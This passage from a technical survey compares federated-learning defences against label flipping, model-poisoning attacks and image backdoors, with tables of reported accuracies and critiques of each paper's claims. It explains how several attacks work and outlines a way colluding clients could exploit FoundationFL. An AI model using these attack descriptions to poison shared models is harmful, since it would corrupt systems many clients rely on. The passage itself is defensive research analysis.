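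On CIFAR-10, FedDefender raised accuracy from 68.80% to 78.17% when the server used plain FedAvg, and from 73.09% to 81.87% when it used Multi-Krum. FedAvg with FedDefender beat all five robust server rules without it, the best of which was the trimmed mean at 75.52%. The median reached only 62.02%, less than plain FedAvg, probably because the clients' data differed so much. For this attack, preparing the honest clients helped more than changing the aggregation rule, and doing both worked best.

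Park and colleagues advertise gains of 17 to 20%. These figures fit relative gains, meaning the gain in accuracy divided by the accuracy without the defence. No gain in final accuracy in the main label-flipping tests exceeds 11 percentage points.

| Dataset, with FedAvg | Without FedDefender | With FedDefender | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 68.80% | 78.17% | 9.37 | 13.6% |
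| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 42.97% | 51.76% | 8.79 | 20.5% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 30.37% | 35.59% | 5.22 | 17.2% |
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 18.88% | 22.11% | 3.23 | 17.1% |

The 18% reported for CIFAR-10 matches the relative gain under the median, where accuracy rose from 62.02% to 72.96%, but not the FedAvg result. On FEMNIST, the model still misclassified more than three in four characters with the defence in place, so a relative gain of 17% means little. The smallest gain was 0.19 points, for the median on TinyImageNet.

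Park and colleagues also found that Multi-Krum's recall, the share of malicious updates that it catches, fell as the honest clients' data became more uneven. The model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell too, from 79.49% at the mildest level of unevenness tested to 66.66% at the most severe. With FedDefender, accuracy was about five points higher at both levels but still fell, from 84.62% to 71.68%.

### Attacks that do not use wrong labels

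FedDefender simulates poison with wrong labels, so attacks that alter the update directly are a harder test. Park and colleagues tried three such attacks, all of which assume that the attacker can see the honest clients' updates or at least their statistics.

LIE (short for "a little is enough") measures how much honest updates vary and adds a shift small enough to be hidden by that variation. STAT-OPT pushes against the average direction of the honest updates by a fixed amount. DYN-OPT instead makes its push as large as possible while keeping the dirty update no farther from any other update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 without FedDefender, then with it.

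| Server rule | LIE | STAT-OPT | DYN-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 73.40 → 79.69 | 73.74 → 79.77 | 62.37 → 68.78 |
| Median | 55.71 → 60.58 | 53.37 → 60.88 | 74.71 → 81.86 |
| Trimmed mean | 39.19 → 42.86 | 64.46 → 82.53 | 72.80 → 81.29 |
| Norm bounding | 12.30 → 14.00 | 64.15 → 82.45 | 72.54 → 81.47 |
| Multi-Krum | 41.46 → 46.30 | 75.56 → 82.33 | 71.49 → 80.94 |
| ResidualBase | 74.53 → 83.19 | 70.24 → 77.81 | 74.40 → 83.48 |

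(ResidualBase gives less weight to parameter values that lie far from a robust estimate based on all the clients.)

FedDefender improved all of these results. Two of the gains under STAT-OPT were about 18 points, larger than any gain under label flipping, so the benefit isn't limited to the kind of poison the clients simulated.

With norm bounding under LIE, however, accuracy rose only from 12.30% to 14.00%, still close to the 10% expected from guessing at random among ten classes. The version of norm bounding in this test discards long updates instead of shortening them. LIE's updates are of ordinary length, so they probably passed while updates from some honest clients with unusual data were discarded, which would have given the attackers a larger share of the average.

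Multi-Krum also did badly under LIE. Its best five rounds averaged 75.80% accuracy without FedDefender and 79.05% with it, but final accuracy was 41.46% and 46.30%, respectively. On CIFAR-100, STAT-OPT kept final accuracy below 32% under every server rule, even with the defence. When the server's rule lets a strong attack through or excludes the wrong clients, better-prepared honest clients evidently can't make up for it.

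### How much the simulated poison contributes

Besides simulating poison during local training, FedDefender distils knowledge from the shared model and updates the parameters twice per batch instead of the usual once. Either of these two changes could raise accuracy even without an attack, especially since training lasted only 100 rounds.

Park and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the method to see what each contributed. With Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10, the meta update alone beat Multi-Krum alone, and the full method did best. The meta update did worse with ordinary distillation than without it, which supports their claim that careless distillation spreads the attackers' errors.

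They also replaced their distillation with FedProx, Scaffold or Moon, three established methods for keeping local models from drifting apart. These methods do not account for a corrupted shared model.

| Local training on CIFAR-10 | FedAvg | Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.80% | 73.09% |
| Meta update with Moon | 73.13% | 78.05% |
| Meta update with FedProx | 74.67% | 80.83% |
| Meta update with Scaffold | 74.81% | 80.32% |
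| Full FedDefender | 78.17% | 81.87% |

Under FedAvg, the replacements kept 4.3 to 6.0 points of the 9.4-point gain. Under Multi-Krum, they kept 5.0 to 7.7 of the 8.8 points. Part of these remaining gains may well come from FedProx and the others, which were designed for clients with non-IID data, rather than from the meta update. FedDefender's own distillation seems to matter most when the server has no defence and the shared model is most corrupted.

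Even the meta update's share of the gain may not depend on the labels being wrong. Park and colleagues do not report a control that runs the same two-step routine with correct labels throughout, or a test without attackers. With Multi-Krum, FedDefender added 6.6 points when 10% of clients were malicious, 8.8 points at 20% and 5.5 points at 25%. A gain that came purely from resisting attacks should shrink towards zero as the attackers disappear. This one shows little sign of that, so part of it probably comes from better training on uneven data.

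### Why a targeted attack can outlast later training

Flipped labels hurt the honest clients' own loss. A targeted attack, which changes the model's answer on a few chosen inputs, may not affect that loss at all. Sun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *FL-WBC*, studied what happens to the shift $v$ in the rounds after such an attack. If each client takes one step per round and every client in those rounds is honest, their result simplifies to

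$$v_t\approx(I-\eta H)\,v_{t-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. In a direction with curvature 5 and a step size of 0.1, each round halves the shift, and about 3% of it remains after five rounds. In a direction with no curvature, the shift stays indefinitely, because honest training has no gradient that would remove it.

Sun and colleagues checked this on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. After the first attack, their measure of $Hv$ was 3.56 and the attack's effect faded quickly. After the later attacks it was 0.07 or less, which fits their finding that attacks last when the shift lies in flat directions.

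This complicates the case for flatter parameters. A shift in a flat direction barely raises the honest clients' loss, so flatness should help against label flipping. It doesn't hinder a targeted attacker, who wants to cause errors only on chosen inputs. Making the loss flatter might even give such an attacker more ways to change the model unnoticed. Park and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks, so whether FedDefender has this side effect is unknown.

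FL-WBC acts on the flat directions directly, without simulated poison. Each honest client finds parameters whose gradients barely change from one training step to the next, a sign of low curvature, and adds random noise to them. In the main tests, the attackers tried to make the shared model misclassify one chosen image. Each round had a one-in-ten chance of being an attack round, in which five of the ten participating clients were malicious. FL-WBC removed the attack's effect within one round when the clients' data were alike and within five rounds when they were not, and it lowered accuracy by less than 5%. The median and the trimmed mean had not removed the effect after ten rounds, though either rule offers little guarantee when half the participants are malicious.

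This schedule left rounds without attacks in which the model could recover. A defence that needs five rounds to undo an attack would probably do less well if attacks came every round. Sun and colleagues also argue that no adaptive attack can succeed because attackers can't predict the noise, but they don't test one. Attackers don't need to predict the noise exactly if they can find a change that survives it on average. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen evasion defences, which is a reason not to rely on such arguments.

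FL-WBC made almost no difference against label flipping. Park and colleagues found that it lowered FedAvg's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 68.80% to 68.25%, and its largest gain on the other three datasets was 1.2 points. This is expected, because flipped labels cause damage in directions where the honest clients' loss is far from flat.

### Reconstructing the attacker's trigger

*FLIP* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2022) uses simulated poison against backdoors, in which a patch or pattern (the trigger) makes the model choose the attacker's class. Honest clients can look for traces of the trigger in the shared model, so they don't have to guess it in advance.

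Each client searches for a mask $m$, which sets where a patch goes, and a pattern $p$, which sets what it looks like. Stamping the patch on an image $x$ gives $x'=(1-m)x+mp$. The client adjusts $m$ and $p$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}\big(F(x'),\,y_t\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert$$

where $y_t$ is a possible target class and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for a large patch. The search thus looks for the smallest patch that turns images into class $y_t$. If an attacker has planted a backdoor, a small patch should be enough. The client then stamps the reconstructed patch on its own images, keeps their correct labels, and trains on them along with the clean images. This teaches the model to ignore the patch. When a client has images from only one of the two classes involved, it trains in that direction alone, so the method can still run on non-IID data.

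As a second defence, FLIP refuses to answer when the finished model classifies an image with low confidence. Zhang and colleagues measured the effects of training and refusal separately in their hardest setting, where four of the ten clients in every round were attackers after the model had converged. The table gives the share of triggered images that fooled the system.

| Dataset | No defence | Refusal only | Training only | Both |
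|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.00% | 51.75% | 22.35% | 1.93% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 99.99% | 98.53% | 30.67% | 17.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.73% | 83.13% | 52.47% | 22.90% |

Most of the protection comes from training on the reconstructed triggers. Refusal alone roughly halves the attack's success rate on MNIST but reduces it very little on the other two datasets. On CIFAR-10, however, the attack still succeeds more than half the time with training alone. Training there mainly lowers the model's confidence in the attacker's answer, so that the system can refuse to give it. The full method also lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 77.83% to 71.28%.

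Zhang and colleagues' own results for Krum don't fully support their claim that all existing defences fail in this setting. On MNIST, Krum held the attack's success rate to 0.14%, with higher clean accuracy than FLIP, and on Fashion-MNIST the two performed almost equally. FLIP's clear advantage is on CIFAR-10, where Krum held the attack's success rate to 18.79% but its clean accuracy fell to 40.29%.

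Another of their experiments bears on whether a defender has to predict the poison correctly. On CIFAR-10, in an easier setting where each attacker took part only once, the attack succeeded 80.46% of the time without a defence. When the clients trained on random white or coloured triggers, it succeeded 81.72% and 80.99% of the time. Reconstructed triggers cut the rate to 7.83%, and the attacker's real trigger, which a defender would not have, cut it to 2.64%. In this experiment, simulated poison that didn't resemble the real trigger gave no protection. FedDefender's gains, by contrast, carried over to very different attacks, which is one more reason to suspect they come partly from something other than the simulated poison.

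FLIP comes with a proof, but only for a single-layer model trained by one honest client and one malicious client. In that setting, the defence cannot lower the model's loss on triggered images if the reconstructed trigger is close enough to the real one. Honest clients cannot check whether it is, because they never see the real trigger.

Zhang and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the defence, reconstructed triggers the same way and trained the backdoor on them. On CIFAR-10 the backdoor worked only 14.02% of the time, but clean accuracy fell to 60.08%, about 11 points lower than under the ordinary attack. They count this as a failed attack, which is fair if the attacker wanted a backdoor, but the loss of accuracy might satisfy an attacker who only wanted to degrade the model.

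### Later tests

No outside group seems to have published a test of FedDefender, so the evidence for it comes from Park and colleagues. *FedBAP* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a rival method, put FLIP through a demanding test. It used 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, with 10 clients taking part in each round. The clients' data were only mildly non-IID. The figures are average success rates for three backdoor attacks over the last 20 rounds, using ResNet18 on CIFAR-10.

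| Defence | BadNets (fixed patch) | LP (poisons selected layers) | A3FL (optimised trigger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.88% | 91.29% | 100.00% |
| FLIP | 4.37% | 8.60% | 100.00% |
| FedBAP | 1.55% | 2.26% | 2.40% |

FLIP did well on average against the first two attacks and had almost no effect on clean accuracy. In some rounds, however, the attacks succeeded far more often than average. On CIFAR-100, BadNets succeeded 5.92% of the time on average but 82.45% of the time in its most successful round, so an operator who stopped training at that round would have deployed a backdoored model.

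FLIP gave no protection against A3FL, which keeps adjusting its trigger to exploit the current shared model. Zhang and colleagues designed FLIP for fixed patches and left changing triggers to future work. The attackers can probably switch to a new trigger as fast as the honest clients learn to ignore the old one.

The A3FL figures should be treated with some caution because *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks in federated learning, reports an error in A3FL's official code. The code allowed pixel values between −2 and 2 instead of between 0 and 1, so the attack could use triggers that no real image could contain. Correcting the error weakened the attack considerably. If Yan and colleagues used the uncorrected code, the error may partly explain FLIP's complete failure.

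A3FL is still a serious threat. In the benchmark's tests on CIFAR-10, it succeeded 96.9% of the time against FedAvg, and none of the seven robust server rules reliably stopped attacks with optimised triggers. Dao and colleagues point out that such rules don't make the model itself harder to fool, and they call for defences that do. This supports preparing the model to resist attacks, although their main comparison doesn't include FLIP or FL-WBC.

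FedBAP attempts this kind of preparation. As in FLIP, honest clients reconstruct a trigger and train on stamped images with correct labels. The server combines the clients' masks into one, and each client fills that mask with the pattern that most disturbs its own network. When the training starts to lose its effect, the server strengthens it. In a test against BadNets, replacing the chosen pattern with a random one raised the attack's average success only from 1.55% to 2.25%, but removing the automatic adjustment of strength raised it to 97.28%. Simulated triggers seem to need the right position and enough strength, while their exact appearance seems to matter much less.

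The right strength may be hard to choose in practice. When Yan and colleagues increased the share of malicious clients to as much as 40%, they set the parameter that controls how fast the strength grows to 1 against BadNets, 1.5 against LP and 3 against A3FL. With 40% malicious clients using A3FL, the backdoor returned at settings below 3, and clean accuracy dropped noticeably at 4. Yan and colleagues chose these values knowing which attack they faced, whereas the operator of a real federation would have to choose without that knowledge.

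## Servers that learn their defence from simulated attacks

The server can also simulate attacks by running a small federation on its own data and making some of the simulated clients malicious. Since it controls the simulation, it can label which updates are malicious and use them to train its aggregation rule. Blanchard and colleagues' proof that one client can control an average does not cover such a rule, because the proof assumes fixed weights and a trained rule can set each client's weight according to the updates it receives.

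### A network that weights the updates

Wan and Chen (2021), in *Robust Federated Learning with Attack-Adaptive Aggregation*, trained a neural network to weight the clients' updates. Their server needs a test set that does not overlap with the clients' data. For each attack it prepares for, the server runs federated training three times on this set and labels every update as honest or dirty. It uses the updates from two runs to train the network and those from the third to check it. The network is trained to output the average of the honest updates alone.

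In a real round, the server then works as follows.

1. It compresses the updates. A round with ten clients yields only ten updates, each with a huge number of parameters, so a network trained on the raw numbers would fit irrelevant details. The server therefore keeps, for each layer of the model, only the few directions along which the updates vary most.
2. It takes the coordinate-wise median as a first estimate $q$ of the honest average.
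3. Two small networks, $Q$ and $K$, turn the estimate and each update $x_i$ into vectors. The server computes the cosine similarity $s_i$ of $Q(q)$ and $K(x_i)$, which should be near +1 for an honest update and near −1 for a dirty one.
4. It converts the similarities into weights,

$$w_i=\frac{e^{c s_i}}{\sum_j e^{c s_j}}$$

and sets any weight below $0.5/n$ to zero, where $n$ is the number of clients.

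5. The weighted average becomes the new estimate, and the server repeats steps 3 and 4.

Wan and Chen set $c=10$, which makes the weights very sensitive to the similarities. Suppose eight honest updates have a similarity of 1 and two dirty ones have 0.9. Each dirty update then gets a weight of 0.042, below the cut-off of 0.05, so the server drops it. But the server would also drop an honest client's update if unusual data lowered its similarity to 0.9.

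Each test had ten clients, one to four of them attackers, and all ten took part in every round. When four attackers planted a backdoor on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 91% of the time with FedAvg, 90% with the median and 13% with the trained network. Averaged over all attacker counts, the trained network's accuracy was 68.6%, slightly below FedAvg's 70.3%. Wan and Chen tested label flipping only on film reviews, where attackers swapped "positive" and "negative". As attackers were added, most of the other aggregation rules lost accuracy quickly, while the trained network stayed relatively accurate.

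They also tested the network on attacks it had not trained on. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with four attackers, who either planted a backdoor or reversed the sign of their updates.

| Attacks in the simulation | Backdoor success | Accuracy under sign reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor only | 13.0% | 59.8% |
| Sign reversal only | 34.2% | 66.6% |
| Both | 38.0% | 44.7% |

Training on one attack also protected against the other. Wan and Chen attribute this to sign reversal changing every coordinate, including those that a backdoor affects. With four attackers, however, the network trained on both attacks did worse against each than a network trained only on the other. Wan and Chen suggest that learning to catch one attack can cause false alarms under another, which makes the network more cautious. Adding every known attack to the simulation therefore won't necessarily improve a server's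 defence.

### A policy that uses each client's history

Wan and Chen's network evaluates each round separately. *Defending Against Sophisticated Poisoning Attacks with RL-based Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced AdaAggRL, which also compares each client with its own earlier rounds. An honest client trains on much the same data every time, so the data inferred from its updates should stay similar. Wang and colleagues did not find this consistency among malicious clients.

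The server can't see the data, so it reconstructs a rough substitute by gradient inversion. It starts with placeholder images and adjusts them until training on them would produce an update in nearly the same direction as the client's. Wang and colleagues use 16 images and 30 adjustment steps per client. They say that this is too few to reveal recognisable pictures, though reconstructing clients' data at all sits awkwardly with the purpose of federated learning. A pretrained network then extracts the images' features, and the server computes four cues:

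- how well the reconstructed images account for the client's update, which indicates how far to trust the other cues
- how similar the client's current images are to its earlier ones
- how similar its current images are to the average over all clients in the round
- how similar its earlier images are to that average

The server learns to combine the cues by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program tries actions and learns to favour those that earn a higher reward. Each round, the program (the policy) outputs four weights that sum to 1 and a threshold $b$ between 0 and 1. A client's score is the weighted sum of its cues. The server rescales the scores and excludes every client whose score is at most $b$ times the highest. It also keeps a count $h$ for each client, adding one when it excludes the client and subtracting one when it doesn't. It divides the client's weight by $\lambda^h$,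 where $\lambda\geq1$, so a client that has often been excluded regains its influence slowly.

The policy learns in a simulated federation that includes attackers. Its reward for round $t$ is $f(\theta^t)-f(\theta^{t+1})$, the drop in the shared model's loss.

Wang and colleagues tested AdaAggRL with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and picked ten clients at random for each of 500 rounds. The four attacks they tested all alter updates directly. Explicit boosting enlarges a malicious update, and inner product manipulation (IPM) makes updates point against the honest ones. Local model poisoning (LMP) solves an optimisation problem each round to find a damaging update. The RL attack learns its strategy in its own simulated federation. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10.

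| Server rule | Explicit boosting | IPM | LMP | RL attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 44.8% | 73.1% | 10.2% | 9.0% |
| Krum | 72.4% | 70.3% | 72.8% | 9.0% |
| FLTrust | 57.9% | 67.1% | 73.1% | 64.5% |
| AdaAggRL | 74.5% | 75.0% | 75.8% | 75.3% |

(FLTrust compares clients' updates with one that the server computes on a small clean dataset.)

AdaAggRL's advantage is modest against the older attacks if the server happens to choose the right rival rule, and large against the RL attack. But the RL attack was not adaptive in the usual sense, because the attacker never retrained against the final defence. Wang and colleagues first trained the attacker against older defences, then trained a temporary defence against it and retrained the attacker against that defence. They trained the final policy against this improved attacker and tested it on the same one. An attacker retrained against the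 final policy might do better. They suggest one such attack, in which the attacker looks for the most damaging update that keeps its reconstructed data stable, but leave it to future work.

These tests also omit label flipping, which may be a difficult case. A client that flips labels the same way every round is consistent, and the four cues compare images without their labels, so the client could look honest on all of them. Wang and colleagues found that some malicious clients deviate steadily enough to look stable over time. Under explicit boosting, the defence performed worse when they removed the two cues that compare a client's past and present images with the average.

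In the same experiments, Wang and colleagues also tested FedDefender, the client-side method of Park and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 after 100 rounds, FedDefender reached 47.1% accuracy under IPM, 42.0% under LMP, 41.5% under the RL attack and 10.1% under explicit boosting, while AdaAggRL stayed between 69.8% and 71.4%. Wang and colleagues do not state which server rule they combined with FedDefender. The rule matters because, if the server used a plain average, Blanchard and colleagues' proof would lead one to expect a result no better than guessing under explicit boosting.

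### Practising against a range of attackers

A server rarely knows which attack it will face, and it may face several at once. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Stackelberg Game*, train a policy meant as a good starting point against many attacks, then adjust it during real training. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. Here the server commits to a defence and each simulated attacker trains against it.

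The policy controls a few settings of existing defences. Some of these settings affect aggregation. Others affect a clean-up step that the server applies to the finished model, for example by limiting the activity of suspicious neurons. With $\theta$ for the policy's parameters, the server looks for

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[J\big(\theta+\eta\hat\nabla J(\tau),\ \phi_\xi^\star,\ \xi\big)\Big]$$

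where $\xi$ is a type of attack, $\tau$ is the record of a training run under that attack, $J$ is the defender's total reward and $\phi_\xi^\star$ is the attacker's best response. The term $\theta+\eta\hat\nabla J(\tau)$ is the policy after one step of adjustment with step size $\eta$. The server thus chooses a policy for how well it works after it has adapted, much as clients in FedDefender choose parameters for how well they work after a step on wrong labels.

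Pre-training repeats four steps.

1. The server draws several types of attack.
2. For each type, it adjusts a copy of the policy using a simulated training run.
3. The simulated attacker trains against the adjusted copy.
4. The server works out how each copy should change to do better against its attacker, and moves the original policy in the average of those directions.

During real training, the server keeps adjusting the policy for the first 50 rounds on MNIST or the first 100 on CIFAR-10. It lacks the clients' data, so it can't measure the true reward and instead estimates it from generated images and simulated triggers. It can also add images and triggers that it reconstructs from the clients' updates. *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning* (2023), an earlier version of the work, notes that servers typically wait one to ten minutes for clients to respond,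 which leaves time for these adjustments.

Li and colleagues tested combinations of attacks on CIFAR-10, using a simpler version of the method that trains only against attackers with fixed strategies. In the hardest combination, some clients used LMP to lower accuracy while others planted a backdoor whose trigger they had split among themselves. The policy kept accuracy at 69.3% and backdoor success at 21.4%. FLTrust with a clean-up step, whose settings Li and colleagues had tuned by hand, had 60.3% accuracy and 84.2% backdoor success. The simulation had included both attacks separately, so this comparison shows only that the policy can handle a new mixture of familiar attacks. Without an attack, the policy barely reduced accuracy, reaching 70.5% against FedAvg's 70.8%.

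### When the real federation differs from the simulation

All three methods train on simulated clients and attackers, and the simulations in the experiments are unusually realistic. Wan and Chen's server has a test set for the same task. The server of Li and colleagues has 100 MNIST or 200 CIFAR-10 images drawn at random from the clients' combined data, and generates more from them. A real server cannot draw such a sample itself, because the clients keep their data. Li and colleagues point out that companies such as Google and Mozilla have trusted testers who accept weaker privacy, but the testers' data may not resemble everyone else's.

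If the real clients are more varied than the simulated ones, the server may learn to accept too narrow a range of updates as honest and exclude clients with rare data. Li and colleagues argue that the simulated data only need to be good enough for learning a defence policy, which is easier than learning the model itself. This is plausible, since their policy controls only a few settings. Wan and Chen also found that a network trained on CIFAR-10 worked on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and in a federation of 100 clients, though it worked better when a smaller share of the clients were attackers.

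The defence suffered more when the real attackers differed from the simulated ones. Wan and Chen trained their network on a backdoor pattern in the top left corner of the image, then had attackers move the pattern or change its spacing. The defence still worked with one or two attackers out of ten, but not reliably with three or four. Several clients with the same unusual update are harder to identify as attackers than one, because they could be honest clients whose images happen to have an object in that part of the frame. For unfamiliar attacks, Wan and Chen suggest lowering $c$, which makes the weights more equal. This protects honest clients from exclusion, but at $c=0$ the server just takes a plain average.

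Li and colleagues found that the defence depends on which attackers the server trains against. The policy trained only against fixed attacks adapted slowly to the RL attack on MNIST and failed to adapt to it on CIFAR-10. A policy trained against RL attackers coped with LMP without having seen it, and did only slightly worse than one that had. This supports Geiping and colleagues' claim that training against a strong attack also protects against others, provided that the simulated attack is stronger than the real one.

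Backdoors were harder to prepare for. When the server knew which class the attacker was targeting but not the trigger, it trained on artificial triggers designed to do as much damage as possible. The real backdoor still worked nearly half the time at the end of training. When the server knew the trigger but not the target class, the defence was unstable because the policy sometimes guarded the wrong class. Reconstructing triggers and data during real training improved the defence considerably. FLIP's tests on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this, since reconstructed triggers protected its clients and random ones did not.

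Li and colleagues also prove a bound on how much a policy's performance against a new attack can differ from its average performance against the simulated ones. The bound grows with the distance between the new attack and the simulated ones, which the server can't measure before it encounters the new attack. Because this distance covers whole training runs, small differences in each round can add up over hundreds of rounds, so the guarantee is probably weak for attacks that differ noticeably from the simulated ones.

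### Synthetic updates that stand in for honest clients

A server can add synthetic updates without simulating an attack. *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues, 2025) presents FoundationFL, in which the server adds copies of one client's update to those it received and then takes an ordinary median or trimmed mean. The copies stand in for additional honest clients, and the server does not train on them.

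To choose which update to copy, the server builds two artificial vectors. One, $g_{\max}$, contains the largest value that any client sent for each parameter, and the other, $g_{\min}$, contains the smallest. Each client's update $g_i$ gets the score

$$s_i=\min\big(\lVert g_i-g_{\max}\rVert,\ \lVert g_i-g_{\min}\rVert\big)$$

and the server copies the update with the highest score, which is the one farthest from both extremes. By default it makes half as many copies as there are clients.

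Honest updates vary so much that malicious ones are hard to tell apart from them, and the copies help by reducing this variation. With 100 clients, suppose 20 attackers all send values for one parameter that lie below every honest value. The median then falls between the 30th and 31st lowest of the 80 honest values, which is too low. Now add 50 copies of an honest update. If the copied value ranks anywhere from 6th to 55th among the honest values, the median equals it exactly. The server therefore uses the copied client's value for most parameters, and the other clients' updates mainly correct that client's extreme values. In a test on MNIST, the copies reduced the average variance of the updates from 3.39 to 0.41.

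The choice of update matters. Fang and colleagues also tried synthetic updates drawn at random from a normal distribution with the same mean and spread as the clients' updates. Under the Trim attack, which is designed to defeat the trimmed mean and the median, this raised the error on MNIST with the trimmed mean from 27% to 91%, probably because the attackers' values had shifted the distribution.

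In the main tests, 20% of clients were malicious and all clients took part in every round. The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10, except in the last column, which shows how often a backdoor worked when attackers enlarged their updates.

| Server rule | No attack | Label flipping | Trim attack | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 22% | 30% | 83% | 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 25% | 32% | 79% | 96% |
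| Trimmed mean with copies | 22% | 23% | 25% | 2% |
| Median | 25% | 30% | 84% | 96% |
| Median with copies | 23% | 25% | 24% | 2% |

Under label flipping, the copies nearly restored FedAvg's attack-free accuracy, whereas the trimmed mean and the median alone did no better than FedAvg under attack. The method also worked on very uneven data. When each client had only four of the ten MNIST digits, the copies cut the median's error under label flipping from 32% to 10%. The method failed when half the clients were malicious, and its error with the trimmed mean reached 64% under one attack.

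Fang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the model $\theta^T$ after $T$ rounds satisfies

$$\lVert\theta^T-\theta^\star\rVert\le\Big(1-\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda}\Big)^T\lVert\theta^0-\theta^\star\rVert+\frac{2B}{\mu}$$

where $\theta^\star$ is the best model without an attack, and $\mu$ and $\lambda$ are lower and upper limits on the curvature of the loss. If $\mu=1$ and $\lambda=9$, the first term shrinks by a tenth each round and falls to 0.5% of its starting value after 50 rounds. The second term does not shrink with more rounds. It depends on such things as how much data the clients have and how varied their gradients are. The model is therefore sure to end up within some distance of the best one, but it need not reach it.

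The proof requires a loss with a single minimum. Neural networks don't have one, so Fang and colleagues rely on experiments for them. The proof also assumes that the server computes the synthetic updates from clean data, but in the actual method the server chooses a client's update and copies it, and that client may be malicious. When Fang and colleagues updated the model with only the chosen update, two of the attacks raised the error on MNIST from 8% to 91%, so the server evidently sometimes chooses a malicious client's update. The full method stopped both attacks.

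Two colluding attackers could exploit this choice. Suppose eight honest clients send +1 for every parameter, one attacker sends −9 and the other sends −4. The second attacker's update is halfway between the extremes, so it gets the highest score and the server adds five copies of it. A trimmed mean that drops two values from each end then averages five values of −4 and six of +1, which gives about −1.3. Without the copies, it would have given +1. The median is still +1, but only because eight of the 15 values are honest.

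Fang and colleagues assume that attackers know the aggregation rule and see every client's update but cannot see the synthetic ones. However, the synthetic updates are copies of client updates chosen by a fixed formula, so such an attacker could work them out. The two attacks that Fang and colleagues call adaptive come from a 2019 paper on evading older defences, and neither targets the formula that chooses which update to copy.

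## The case for detecting and removing dirty updates

A server that can identify dirty updates does not need to prepare the model for them. Preparation can only reduce the damage that dirty updates do to the average, whereas removing them all prevents it. Honest clients can also train as usual, without trial steps on wrong labels or reconstructed triggers.

With detection, the defender also might not have to predict the attack. FLIP's clients gained nothing from training on random triggers that didn't resemble the real one. A detector mainly needs examples of honest updates, and the server receives new ones every round.

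In a label-flipping attack, a client trains on wrong labels and sends an update of ordinary size, so clipping won't catch it. But the wrong labels determine the direction of the update and leave a recognisable pattern in it.

### The trace in the last layer

The last layer of a classifier turns the network's internal description of an image, a vector $h$, into a score for each class. The score for class $c$ is $w_c\cdot h$, where $w_c$ holds the weights for that class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities $p_c$. With the usual loss, an image labelled $y$ produces this gradient for the weights of class $c$:

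$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_c}=\big(p_c-\mathbb{1}[c=y]\big)\,h$$

The term $\mathbb{1}[c=y]$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for every other class.

Suppose a model distinguishes only 1s from 7s, and it gives a picture of a 7 a probability of 0.9 of being a 7.

| Label on the picture | Gradient for the "7" weights | Gradient for the "1" weights |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (honest) | $-0.1h$ | $+0.1h$ |
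| 1 (flipped) | $+0.9h$ | $-0.9h$ |

Training moves the weights against the gradient, so the honest client slightly strengthens the link between this picture and "7", while the malicious client weakens it nine times as strongly. This difference in size grows as the model improves. Early in training, when the model gives "7" a probability of 0.5, the two gradients already point in opposite directions but have the same length. With ten classes, flipping the label doesn't change the last-layer gradients for the other eight, because $p_c h$ doesn't depend on the label.

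A rule that compares whole updates, as Krum does, can easily miss this trace. ResNet18 has about 11 million parameters, and only about a thousand of them are last-layer weights for classes 1 and 7. Ordinary differences between honest clients' updates in the rest of the network can hide the trace.

LFighter (Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2024) checks only the part of each update where an attack should leave a trace. The server uses the last-layer gradients to work out which classes an attacker is probably confusing. It then extracts each client's gradients for those classes, clusters them, and drops the updates in the cluster that looks malicious. LFighter needs no clean data or simulated attack.

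The trace is harder to read when the clients' data differ. A client with no 7s produces the gradient $p_7h$ for the "7" weights on every image. This gradient has the same sign as the attacker's, because there are no 7s to push the other way, but it's usually much weaker. As the data become more uneven, more of the honest clients fall between the two clusters. In *AntiFLipper*, Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2025) tested LFighter on CIFAR-10 with 40% of clients flipping labels. It reached 70.0% accuracy when the clients' data were alike and 64.6% when they were mildly non-IID, compared with 47.2% and 51.0% for FedAvg.

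### Clients that help with the checking

AntiFLipper moves the test to the clients. A model trained mostly by honest clients will classify a 7 as a 7, so it will appear inaccurate when tested by a client that has labelled its 7s as 1s. Each round goes as follows.

1. The server sends out the shared model, and a protected program on each client measures how accurate it is on that client's own labelled data.
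2. The client trains as usual and returns its model together with that one number.
3. The server compares each accuracy with the average over all active clients. It adjusts the client's trust score by 0.1 times the squared difference, upwards for clients above the average and downwards for those below. With $N$ clients, each starts with a trust of $1/N$, and the server rescales the scores to sum to 1.
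4. From the third round on, the server counts the rounds in which a client's trust is below 0.0005. After six such rounds it removes the client for good.
5. The server averages the remaining models, using trust as the weight.

For example, if 40 of 100 clients swap every label, and the shared model scores 90% on honest data and 2% on swapped data, the average accuracy is 54.8%. Each malicious client loses $0.1\times0.528^2\approx0.028$ in trust, more than its starting trust of 0.01, so its weight drops to zero at once.

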